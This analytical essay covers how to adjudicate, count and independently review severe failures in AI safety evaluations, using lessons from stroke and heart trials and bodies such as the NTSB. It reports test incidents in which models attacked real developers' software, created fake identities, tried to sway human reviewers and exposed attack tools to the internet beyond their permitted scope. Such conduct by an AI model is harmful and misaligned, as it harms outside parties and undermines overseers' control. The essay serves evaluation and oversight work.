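A committee can correct hundreds of labels without changing a trial's result if the errors are equally common in both groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, and 100 untreated patients and 80 treated patients have a stroke. The ratio of treated to untreated strokes is 0.80. If doctors miss a quarter of the strokes in each group, they count 75 untreated and 60 treated, and the ratio is still 0.80. These errors are *random* in the sense that they do not depend on the treatment. The smaller counts make the estimate less precise but do not favour either group.

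*One-sided* errors depend on the treatment. If doctors expect the drug to work and miss a quarter of the strokes only among treated patients, they count 100 strokes in the control group and 60 in the treated group. The ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.60, so the drug appears twice as effective as it is.

False alarms affect the result differently from missed events. They can make a real effect look smaller even when they fall equally on both groups. If doctors wrongly add 20 strokes to each group, counts of 100 and 80 become 120 and 100, and the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.83.

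*Outcome assessment by central adjudicators in randomised stroke trials*, by Godolphin, Bath and colleagues, simulated one-sided error by changing the committee's labels from real trials in the treatment's favour until the estimated effect was clearly different. In trials with a yes-or-no outcome, this required changing the labels of between 2.1% and 6% of participants. The altered labels still agreed closely with the originals in all but one trial, so high overall agreement can't rule out a one-sided error large enough to change the estimated effect.

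For random errors, they simulated trials in which doctors missed the same share of events in both groups. In one example with 5,000 patients and 1,000 events, doctors had to miss 649 events before a real effect stopped being statistically significant. That is 64.9% of the events but only 13% of the patients, so the contrast with 2.1% to 6% is smaller than it looks. The two simulations also had different stopping points, since this one stopped when the effect lost significance and the other when the estimate changed.

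### When the first assessors know the treatment

Doctors who don't know which treatment a patient received have little opportunity to make errors that favour one side, so a committee should matter more when doctors do know. Cochrane's systematic review *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* tested this across 47 trials with 275,078 patients and outcomes that required some judgement. Cochrane's researchers divided the treatment effect based on local assessments by the effect based on the committee's. A ratio of 1 means the two effects were equal, and a ratio below 1 means the local assessments made the treatment look better.

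| Local assessors | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the treatment | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Knew it, but the committee's events were found independently of them | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Knew it and chose which events the committee saw | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

The overall ratio was 1.00. The three groups differed more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03), but the evidence that committees correct exaggerated benefits comes from only two trials. In the ten trials where local assessors chose the events, the difference tended in the opposite direction. A committee that reviews only those events can reject some but cannot restore any that the assessors left out.

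Trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors provide stronger evidence of one-sided error. Godolphin and colleagues cite a review of such trials by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, in which unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 36% on average for yes-or-no outcomes that required judgement.

The MR CLEAN trial looks like a good test of blinded adjudication, because patients knew their treatment and the outcome was partly subjective. It compared usual stroke care with and without a procedure to open the blocked artery. After 90 days, a research nurse phoned all 500 patients, or someone close to them, and rated their disability on a seven-point scale. Neurologists who did not know which treatment each patient had received then rated the patients from the nurse's written reports.

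van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, found that the neurologists changed 53 ratings, or 10.6%, each by a single point. The changes were spread almost evenly, at 10.3% of treated patients and 10.9% of the others. The procedure multiplied the odds of a better outcome by 1.60 on the nurse's ratings and 1.67 on the committee's.

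This is a weaker test of unblinded judgement than it seems. Nobody had told the nurse which treatment each patient received, but patients could reveal it, and nobody tested how often the nurse could tell. The committee also relied on the nurse's reports, so it could not correct anything the reports left out or described misleadingly.

In REVASCAT, a smaller trial of a similar procedure, the local ratings did suggest a larger benefit. Treatment multiplied the odds of a better outcome by about 2.0 according to the local ratings and 1.75 according to the committee's. The trial had only 206 patients, so the difference could easily be due to chance. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local investigators slightly overestimated the drugs' effect on the time before a cancer worsened, but not on how many patients responded to treatment.

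Knowing the treatment can therefore cause one-sided error, but doesn't always. The glucose comparison in ADVANCE is another exception, since doctors who knew the treatment reported a slightly smaller benefit than the blinded committee did. Laboratory tests and scans settled many of its outcomes, so expectations probably had less influence on the labels.

### When the outcome needs judgement

Assessors disagree more when they have to interpret an event. In one stroke trial that Godolphin and colleagues reviewed, doctors reported serious adverse events in 1,031 patients and the committee found them in 1,022. But they agreed only 54% of the time on how likely the treatment was to have caused an event.

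Even a heart attack can be hard to identify. Hata and colleagues point to PURSUIT, a trial in patients who already had acute heart problems, where the committee's labels gave meaningfully different estimates of the treatment effect. A new heart attack is harder to recognise in these patients than in most people with diabetes.

*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compared deaths with hospital admissions in seven blinded trials covering 46,691 patients. Depending on the trial, committees confirmed 88% to 99% of reported deaths from heart or circulatory disease and 62% to 88% of reported admissions for heart failure. The treatment effects based on investigators' reports and on committees' decisions also matched less closely for admissions, though seven trials are too few to measure that difference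 precisely.

Many of the rejected admissions were still serious. In the largest heart-failure trial of the seven, 36.7% of patients with a confirmed first admission later died, compared with 36.4% of those whose first admission the committee had rejected. Among patients with no reported admission, 14.2% died. Some rejected admissions may have been poorly documented cases of heart failure. Others may have had different causes but still indicated poor health.

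PARAGON-HF, another of the seven, shows how strict criteria can affect a borderline result. It compared the drug combination sacubitril/valsartan with valsartan alone in 4,822 patients. The main outcome combined deaths from heart or circulatory disease with all admissions for heart failure. According to a briefing document by the FDA (2020), the US drug regulator, the rate ratio based on the committee's labels was 0.87 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.01, p = 0.06), so the trial narrowly failed.

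The doctors' labels gave a ratio of 0.84 (interval 0.74 to 0.97, p = 0.01). The estimated benefit was similar, but the additional events made the estimate more precise. Wandel and colleagues report that the committee had rejected nearly 92% of the unconfirmed cases because the records did not adequately document the symptoms, signs or treatment that the definition required. Novartis sponsored all seven trials and employed several of the study's authors, so it had an interest in the argument that the criteria were too strict.

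The registered analysis used the committee's labels, but the FDA questioned the value of adjudication in a blinded trial with expert doctors and asked its advisers to consider the analysis based on the doctors' labels as well. Healio's *FDA panel supports expanded indication for sacubitril/valsartan in some with HFpEF* (2020) reports that the advisers voted 12 to 1 for wider use of the drug but did not agree on which patients should receive it. They also had evidence from an earlier trial, so the vote does not show that they preferred the doctors' labels.

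The FDA also suggested weighting events by the strength of the evidence. A panel reviewing AI failures could do this by recording a probability for each doubtful event. Eight well-documented severe events and four that reviewers consider 50% likely would then count as ten.

Even with better definitions, committees still disagree on some cases. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* describes a diabetes trial in which two committees judged the same 998 possible admissions for heart failure. They agreed on 82.7% of them. The first committee confirmed 692 and the second confirmed 661. The comparison between the drug and placebo was nearly identical whichever committee's decisions were used.

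### What carries over to AI evaluations

The trial evidence supports blinding the first people who read a transcript, rather than relying on a blinded panel to correct them later. If the first readers are blinded, a panel will probably add little to the judgment of whether a model logged in to a forbidden server. A panel is more likely to be worth convening when the question is whether the model meant to deceive someone, or when the first readers knew which version they were judging.

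These results are less reassuring for counts. Trials mainly compare two groups, so errors can cancel out. In ADVANCE, the committee reduced the number of patients with a main outcome by 13% while leaving the treatment effects almost unchanged. A developer who wants to know how often a model broke into real companies needs an accurate count.

Even random errors can reverse a decision that depends on a difference between counts. In the invented example, the panel found 3 severe runs from the old version and 9 from the new. If it had missed a third of each, it would have counted 2 and 6. The new version would still have three times as many, but the gap would fall from 6 to 4, below the threshold for delaying release. A few wrong labels mattered much less in ADVANCE because more than 2,000 patients had events.

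Trials also assign patients to treatments at random, which makes the groups similar. AI evaluators can achieve something comparable by giving both versions the same tasks. But blinded reviewers could still excuse more of the new version's failures if it explains its actions more persuasively. An evaluator could test for this by mixing known severe cases from each version into the review and comparing how many the reviewers miss.

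Definitions of AI failures are also less exact, so agreement on why a model acted as it did may be closer to the 54% that doctors and the committee reached on the causes of adverse events.

The losses in PARAGON-HF are a more direct warning that a panel that requires a log to show every step of an intrusion will reject real intrusions when the log is incomplete. The specimen protocol guards against this by labelling runs with incomplete records "unknown".

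In the invented example, 28 of the 40 flagged runs did not count as severe. Suppose five of these had incomplete logs, four from the old version and one from the new. Counting all five as severe would change the totals to 7 for the old version and 10 for the new, and the gap of three would be too small to delay the release. The developer should then try to recover the logs or repeat the tests before relying on either count.

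## What a handful of events can show

Even with complete logs and correct labels, the developer in the invented example would have only 12 severe runs to compare. Many tests produce fewer, and some produce none.

### A test with no events

Suppose a model completes n runs and reviewers find no severe event. If every run has the same chance p of a severe event, and one run does not affect another, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean test only 5% likely:

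(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, the rule of three used earlier for unflagged runs.

After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%. If customers start 100,000 runs a day and those runs resemble the test, a rate of 0.3% means 300 severe events a day. The true number could also be zero. To rule out more than one event a day, the developer would need 300,000 clean runs.

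The rule gives slightly too high a bound for very small tests. After ten clean runs it gives 30%, while solving the equation exactly gives 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends an exact formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, for example, the bound after 1,000 clean runs is 0.46%.

In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against treating zero events as proof that a treatment is harmless. It advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to AI tests. If a review catches only half of severe events, the bound doubles to 0.6%. Anthropic's intrusions came from runs with at least ten hours of active work, so 1,000 clean runs of one hour each would provide little evidence about that risk.

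The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety specialists use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, which can make these effects look more common than they are. A developer who reported a failure rate of 0.3% after a test with no failures would make a similar mistake.

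### Three events against nine

The reviewers in the invented example confirmed 3 severe runs from the old version and 9 from the new, out of 1,000 each. If both versions were equally prone to severe failures, each of the 12 severe runs would be equally likely to come from either version. The chance that three or fewer would come from the old version is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. A two-sided test also counts results that are equally lopsided in the other direction, so p = 0.15.

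This does not show that the versions are equally safe. The 95% interval for the ratio of their failure rates runs from 0.75 to 17, so the new version could be slightly safer or far more dangerous. If the new version really failed three times as often, in 9 runs per 1,000 rather than 3, a test of this size would give p below 0.05 only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take nearly 3,000 runs of each version.

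The specimen protocol avoids this problem by delaying release when the gap reaches five events, whatever the p-value. With the same threefold difference, it would delay the release about two times in three. It would also cause some false alarms. If both versions failed in 6 runs per 1,000, it would still delay the release about one time in ten.

With so few events, a couple of labels can change the result.

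| Labels counted | Old version | New version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the reviewers confirmed them | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| Two old-version events relabelled harmless | 1 | 9 | 0.02 |
| Two new-version events relabelled harmless | 3 | 7 | 0.34 |
| Only events both first reviewers called severe | 2 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Events that either first reviewer called severe | 5 | 11 | 0.21 |

Reviewers who knew which version they were judging and trusted the old one could produce the second row by giving it the benefit of the doubt twice. Reviewers who favoured the new version could produce the third row, which would also cut the gap to four and let the release go ahead.

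Suppose that blinded reviewers wrongly dismiss two of the 12 events, and that they are equally likely to dismiss any of them. The chance that both come from the old version is 3/12 × 2/11, or about 5%, so blinding makes a spurious "significant" difference much less likely. But the two events are still lost, and there is a 55% chance that both come from the new version, in which case the release would go ahead by accident.

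Changing two labels matters much less when there are many events, as in the ADVANCE trial. Counts of 300 and 337 events, from 100,000 runs of each version, also give p = 0.15, but relabelling two of the 300 lowers p only to 0.13. Blinding is therefore most useful when there are few events.

Drug-safety researchers test for this fragility. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests basing the main calculation on cases with a definite diagnosis, then repeating it with all observed cases, and again with up to ten times as many to allow for under-reporting. An AI evaluator could publish a table like the one above, along with the smallest number of label changes that would reverse the decision.

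### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's July incident shows that a small set of real events can be used to estimate a rate, but only roughly. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute tested seven models on two practice networks. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The 19 actions were not independent, so dividing them by 122 to get 15.6% would be misleading. An agent that has created one fake identity to get its code approved is much more likely to create another than a fresh agent is to create one. Seventeen actions by one model can therefore be much weaker evidence than 17 separate runs that each went wrong.

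Even the runs were not fully independent. AISI found that one agent had left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and that later agents found and used them. A later run could therefore go wrong because an earlier one had, so the interval understates the true uncertainty. But four Mythos 5 runs independently used public tunnelling services to expose attack tools to the internet, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

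A comparison between models needs the number of runs for each.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% (11.4% to 35.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% (0.5% to 14.5%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8.0%) |

The other five models averaged about nine runs each. After nine clean runs, a model's rate could still be as high as 28%, so their clean records are weak evidence that any one of them has a low rate.

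Fisher's exact test, which allows for groups of different sizes, gives p = 0.02 for Mythos 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the runs are independent. If four of the nine Mythos 5 runs were linked and an evaluator counted them as one, the comparison would be 6 of 40 against 1 of 35, and p would rise to 0.11.

The models may also have faced different conditions. In some runs, AISI misconfigured the prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. If Mythos 5 had more of these runs, part of the difference could come from the prompt. A fair comparison would need the counts for each model under each condition.

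These percentages don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. AISI had opened the internet connection, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. It wanted to find out what the models could do, and said it could not tell how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

Small changes to a test can greatly alter how often a model misbehaves. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran simulated hacking tests in which the model could attack outside software projects. When they added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", such attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. They had also chosen the ten scenarios in which the model misbehaved most often in early testing, so even the figure of 26 in 50 does not represent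 its behaviour in a typical scenario.

### What one event proves

A single well-documented event proves that a behaviour is possible. AISI called the behaviour in its test "possible, sustained, and new", a description that doesn't depend on how often it happens. Showing that a behaviour is possible is enough to justify blocking the route the agent used, but not to estimate how often the behaviour will happen. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had one bad run in 35, includes rates of both one in 200 and one in seven.

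Reviewers can't identify a cause from one event either, because everything present at the time is a candidate. The faulty prompt was an obvious candidate in July, but AISI found that agents had also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. The prompt may have made the behaviour more likely, but it wasn't necessary. AISI could establish this only because it had several runs to compare.

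### Near misses

A *near miss* is a run that goes partway towards a severe event. Near misses are more common than severe events, so counting them can make a comparison look much stronger. If the old version in the invented example had 30 near misses and the new one 60, p would be about 0.002. But this difference supports a claim about severe events only if near misses turn into severe events equally often in both versions.

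AISI's follow-up study suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They recorded how far each model went towards attacking an outside software project, in five stages from investigating a target to trying to deliver malicious code. All eight often investigated a target, but they differed widely in how often they tried to deliver malicious code.

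| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
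| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two models never reached the final stage, but their reasoning suggests different risks. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected an obstacle, such as being unable to create an account, so it might go further without one. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it considered the attack out of bounds. These explanations come from the models' written reasoning, which may not be accurate, and Järviniemi and colleagues call the results indicative.

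Some near misses are only unfinished runs. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of its 200 runs and tried to influence a human reviewer in 11. But 153 runs ended early because the model had filled its working memory, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

A review should record what stopped each near miss. iTnews reports that an attack by GPT-5.6 Sol in the July incident failed only because its malicious server used a network port that ordinary systems would never contact. Such a near miss is more worrying than a run in which the model recognises a real company and stops by itself.

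### Rerunning the same situation

Evaluators can often restart an AI system from the moment before it acted and see what it does next. In one of Anthropic's July incidents, the internal research model recognised a real company and broke off its attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, it backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the apparent good judgement in the original transcript was unusual.

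If the 5.5% chance of stopping applied independently to every ten actions, the model would stop within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If its choices were strongly linked, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic could not tell which was closer to the truth.

Reruns are most useful for studying causes, because an evaluator can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into the transcript of Mythos 5's malicious-package incident. In reruns without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

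Järviniemi and colleagues edited the notes that Mythos 5 received about its earlier work in the AISI test. When they made 16 edits indicating that the software maintainer was a real person outside the test, the model continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The original incident alone could not have shown whether the model continued because it lacked information about the maintainer or because it had not been told not to attack.

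Reruns need two assumptions. The simulated continuation must resemble the original closely enough for the model to behave as it would have done, and the chosen moment must be relevant to the question. Twenty-five reruns of one incident also remain evidence about one incident. Their rate covers only the second half of this product:

rate of severe events = chance of reaching the situation × chance of acting badly once there

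A model might attack in every rerun and still be safe in most use if the situation almost never arises.

### Bayesian pooling

Bayesian methods combine new results with a starting belief about the rate, called a *prior*. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins* describes a stopping rule for a trial of a vein-widening procedure in people with multiple sclerosis. The investigators chose a neutral prior, treating every possible rate of serious adverse events as equally likely. They would consider stopping if the results made it at least 90% probable that the rate exceeded 4%. Two events among the first 27 patients would meet that threshold, but among 28 patients it would take three. An AI evaluator could set a similar rule for pausing a test before the test begins.

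A prior can also include evidence from earlier tests. Suppose a new model has 1,000 clean runs and its predecessor had 4,000. Counting all 5,000 equally lowers the upper bound from 0.3% to 0.06%. Counting each old run as a quarter of a new one gives 0.15%. The evaluator has to assume the two models behave alike, which is often what the test is meant to find out.

A low failure rate in one model may not carry over to the next. In the AISI study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 runs, which puts the upper bound on its rate at 0.6%, or three runs in 500. The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried it in about 35 of 500 runs, far above that bound. Evidence from an older model is safer as a reason to test the new one for a known problem than as a reason to run fewer tests.

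Repeated scenarios raise a similar problem within one model. The 300 clean runs of Opus 5.5 came from 100 scenarios, each run three times. The upper bound would be 1% if all 300 runs were independent, but 3% if the model always did the same thing in the same scenario, because the repeats would then add no information.

### Shared labels across developers

Developers could learn more from rare events by combining their records, but only if their labels mean the same thing. Anthropic's first search found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs, a rate almost 2,000 times lower than AISI's 10 of 122. That difference is very weak evidence about the relative safety of the models, because the two organisations counted different things under different conditions.

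The same models can also get very different scores in different tests. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never reached the final stage. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the worst, but they used different scenarios and definitions of the worst behaviour, so averaging their results would not show whether Opus 5 fails in 1% or 30% of such tests.

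AISI's study applied the same five stages to models from two developers in the same scenarios, so its readers can at least compare the models on a common scale. But a common scale does not ensure that the models respond to a simulation in the same way. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the newer models' better record was due to this.

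Another limit of pooling clean results is that it bounds only the average rate across models. If three developers each reported 1,000 clean runs under the same definition, the upper bound on that average would be 0.1%, but one model could still have a rate of 0.3% if the other two had a rate of zero. A customer who uses only one of the models would therefore learn nothing about that model from the other 2,000 runs without some reason to think the three behave alike.

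## Sharing the review among several organisations

An outside organisation can check the developer's report, review the evidence in parallel with others, vote on a joint panel, or lead the review. Its powers differ greatly between these roles, and the table shows a typical division of control for each.

| | Outsider checks the developer's report | Parallel reviews | Joint panel | Public body leads |
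|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evidence | Developer | A coordinator, who sends everyone the same material | Members, by agreement | Public body, using legal powers |
| Who decides | Developer, then the outsider comments | Each reviewer separately | Members, by vote | Public body alone |
| Who pays | Developer or donors | Coordinator | Members' organisations | Taxpayers |
| Who may redact | Developer | Coordinator | Whoever the members agree on | Public body, within the law |
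| Who publishes | Outsider, sometimes only with the developer's consent | Coordinator | Panel | Public body |

### Checking the developer's report

This arrangement is the easiest to set up because the developer has already gathered the evidence and written the argument. The Frontier Model Forum calls such a check "confirmation". It warns that documents describe how a system is meant to work, which may not be how it works in practice. The design of Anthropic's test environment, for example, described a simulation without internet access, so someone who read only the design would have had no reason to expect an intrusion.

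In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues checked one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The section made eight claims to argue that the company's models posed little risk from misalignment, the first being that they were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also included a review by Claude, which was not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

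Jurkovic and colleagues based their review on the internal report alone and described the review as relatively lightweight. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept its conclusions. Anthropic did not use its veto, which is reassuring about this one review. But a veto can keep unfavourable reviews from being published, so published reviews cannot show how often a company would use it.

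A careful reader can still find a weak argument in a developer's report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found Anthropic's February conclusion inadequately supported and noted that the company's judgement of its model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences.

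Outsiders can also bring their own evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from unreleased tests.

Checking the developer's report therefore guards against overconfident reasoning, but much less against a selective choice of evidence.

### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

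METR's November review covered a different section of the August Risk Report, on the danger that AI systems could automate research and development. METR had a private version of the report and extensive other data from inside the company. Since the October and November reviews addressed different questions, comparing them can't show how much the wider access changed METR's conclusions.

Although METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk, it thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Models should cross such a threshold while the risk is still low, because the threshold gives no warning if a company acknowledges the crossing only once the risk is high.

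A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), helps explain why the answer was uncertain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

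Such an estimate can leave it unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. Under a hypothetical rule that triggers an alarm when AI doubles the pace of progress, the estimate of 1.9 falls just short, but the interval extends well beyond 2. The rule's wording also matters, because a reviewer who counted the total pace would put Anthropic much closer to the threshold than one who counted only the part due to AI. If AI caused two-thirds of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to only 1.6 times the old rate.

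The date adds more uncertainty. METR's study included models that finished training as late as October, while the threshold question concerned mid-July. A reviewer using only the evidence available in July would have had a shorter trend to examine.

Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous Risk Report. The company wrote the rule, revised it and was the first to apply it to its own models. A second party is valuable because the company has a commercial reason to read an ambiguous rule in its own favour.

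Some of METR's staff disagreed about the acceleration study, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". That is a stronger claim than METR's formal finding about July. Recording reviewers' separate views helps readers judge how firm an organisation's conclusion is.

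Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR was able to disclose this, and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

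The October reviewers lost nothing to redaction because they had seen little beyond the report, while the researchers with much deeper access could not publish most of their best evidence.

### Parallel reviews

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses separate laboratories to identify chemicals. Its inspectors collect and seal samples, and its own laboratory divides them and sends parts to at least two outside laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests. Each laboratory does its own analysis and reports to the OPCW, which compares the results.

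The OPCW also includes control samples whose contents it knows. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a different chemical weapon. The OPCW replied that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample and was unrelated to the samples from Salisbury. An AI evaluator who plants known cases among the real ones should keep the list of planted cases with the results, or a planted failure could be reported in the news as real.

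AI evaluators could copy this system with little effort. Unlike a chemical sample, a transcript doesn't run out, so a coordinator can send it to any number of reviewers. The coordinator can also use a digest to prove that they all received the same file. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle, because each additional recipient could leak the material.

Separate reviews reduce the influence of any one organisation's loyalties and stop reviewers from deferring to each other. They don't correct errors in evidence that all the reviewers receive. In Salisbury, the OPCW's inspectors collected their own samples, so they did not have to rely only on what the British authorities gave them. Reviewers of an AI evaluation who all receive the same incomplete set of transcripts from the developer have no independent evidence to check it against.

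Reviewers can also share methods or funding. Two organisations that screen transcripts with the same language model may miss the same events. METR lists the AI Security Institute among its donors. A joint finding by the two could still be right, but readers should know about the funding.

A second review also isn't parallel if the reviewers have already read the first. The UK institute published its account of the July incident in August, and Anthropic assessed the same transcripts later. Anthropic's researchers could correct or add to the institute's account, but their agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had not seen each other's conclusions.

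When two organisations search separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose that one finds 12 severe runs in the invented example and the other finds 10, with 8 runs on both lists. The second organisation found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all severe runs, there are about 15 in total:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

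Together the organisations found 14 different runs, so they probably missed about one. This estimate assumes that a run found by one organisation is no more likely to be found by the other. If some failures are hard for everyone to spot, the true total will be higher. The two organisations must also define "severe" the same way, or some of the differences between their findings will come from their definitions rather than from missed runs.

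### A joint panel

On a joint panel, people from several organisations examine the same evidence and vote. The developer's member can explain an unfamiliar log entry at once, and the others can challenge the explanation. A panel can decide faster than separate reviewers whose conclusions someone then has to reconcile.

One member with a fixed position can distort the vote. Under the assumptions used earlier, a majority of three independent reviewers catches 90% of severe events. If the developer's member always votes "harmless", the other two must both vote "severe", and the panel catches only 64%. Requiring unanimity would give the developer a veto.

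Including a rival company can cause the opposite problem. If its representative always votes "severe", only one of the other two needs to agree. The panel then catches 96% of severe events but wrongly labels 19% of harmless runs as severe, compared with 3% for three independent reviewers. Few people would vote "severe" every time, but a mild tendency to do so would move the results in the same direction.

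Members can reduce the pressure to agree by locking their votes before they meet, as individual reviewers do. A panel that works together for years may still develop shared habits, just as the pairs of physicians who discussed cases came to agree more with each other but hardly more with anyone else. Developers' engineers are hard to blind because they are likely to recognise their own model, so they may be more useful as witnesses than as voters.

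### A public body in charge

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes with help from the companies involved but draws the conclusions alone. After a crash, it names as *parties* the organisations whose expertise it needs, such as the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, takes part by law. Specialists from the parties join NTSB-led groups that examine subjects such as the engines or the flight recorders.

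The parties help establish the facts and may submit their own proposed findings. They do not take part in the NTSB's analysis, and only the board members vote on the probable cause. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers as their representatives, and they must keep unreleased information confidential.

The NTSB enforces these terms. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash because Tesla had released information about the crash without approval. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice. In 2024 the NTSB penalised Boeing for giving reporters non-public information about a door plug that had blown out of a Boeing plane. Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the information it produced.

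Under such a system, a developer can't choose the evidence or block publication, and the public body doesn't depend on the developer's fees. The companies still have considerable influence because they know the technology best. RAND, a US research institute, warned in a study of the NTSB around 2000 that the parties most likely to help with an investigation were also likely to be sued over the crash. A party might therefore steer investigators towards someone else's mistake. Several parties with competing interests can check one another, since an engine maker will question an airline's account if it blames the engine.

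A developer investigated alone faces no such rival. An AI version of the system might include the company that built the test environment, the organisation whose computers the model entered and the outside evaluator. In Anthropic's July incidents, for example, Anthropic and Irregular could have given separate accounts of who was responsible for the internet connection.

A public body is also not neutral about its own mistakes. The UK institute investigated an incident in its own test, for which it had opened the internet connection and misconfigured some of the prompts. It disclosed both facts, but another body would have been better placed to judge how much they mattered. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974 partly because its investigations may have to criticise the FAA.

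### Who pays, who redacts and who publishes

METR is funded by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But those companies give it access to their models and a large amount of free use, which it needs for its evaluations, research and engineering. A company that disliked a report could therefore make METR's later work harder, even though it gives METR no money.

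Careers and friendships can create pressure too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of METR's acceleration report during the project. The researcher declined, and METR has since changed its policy to require recusal after such an offer. METR said none of its employees held equity in Anthropic at the time. It had acknowledged in May that some had strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

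Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but bank examiners are more independent of the companies they review. US law gives them access and bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave, from working for a bank they recently supervised. National banks must pay fees to their supervisor, so they cannot withhold money over a finding they dislike. An AI company can still choose which evaluator to admit and whether to renew the arrangement.

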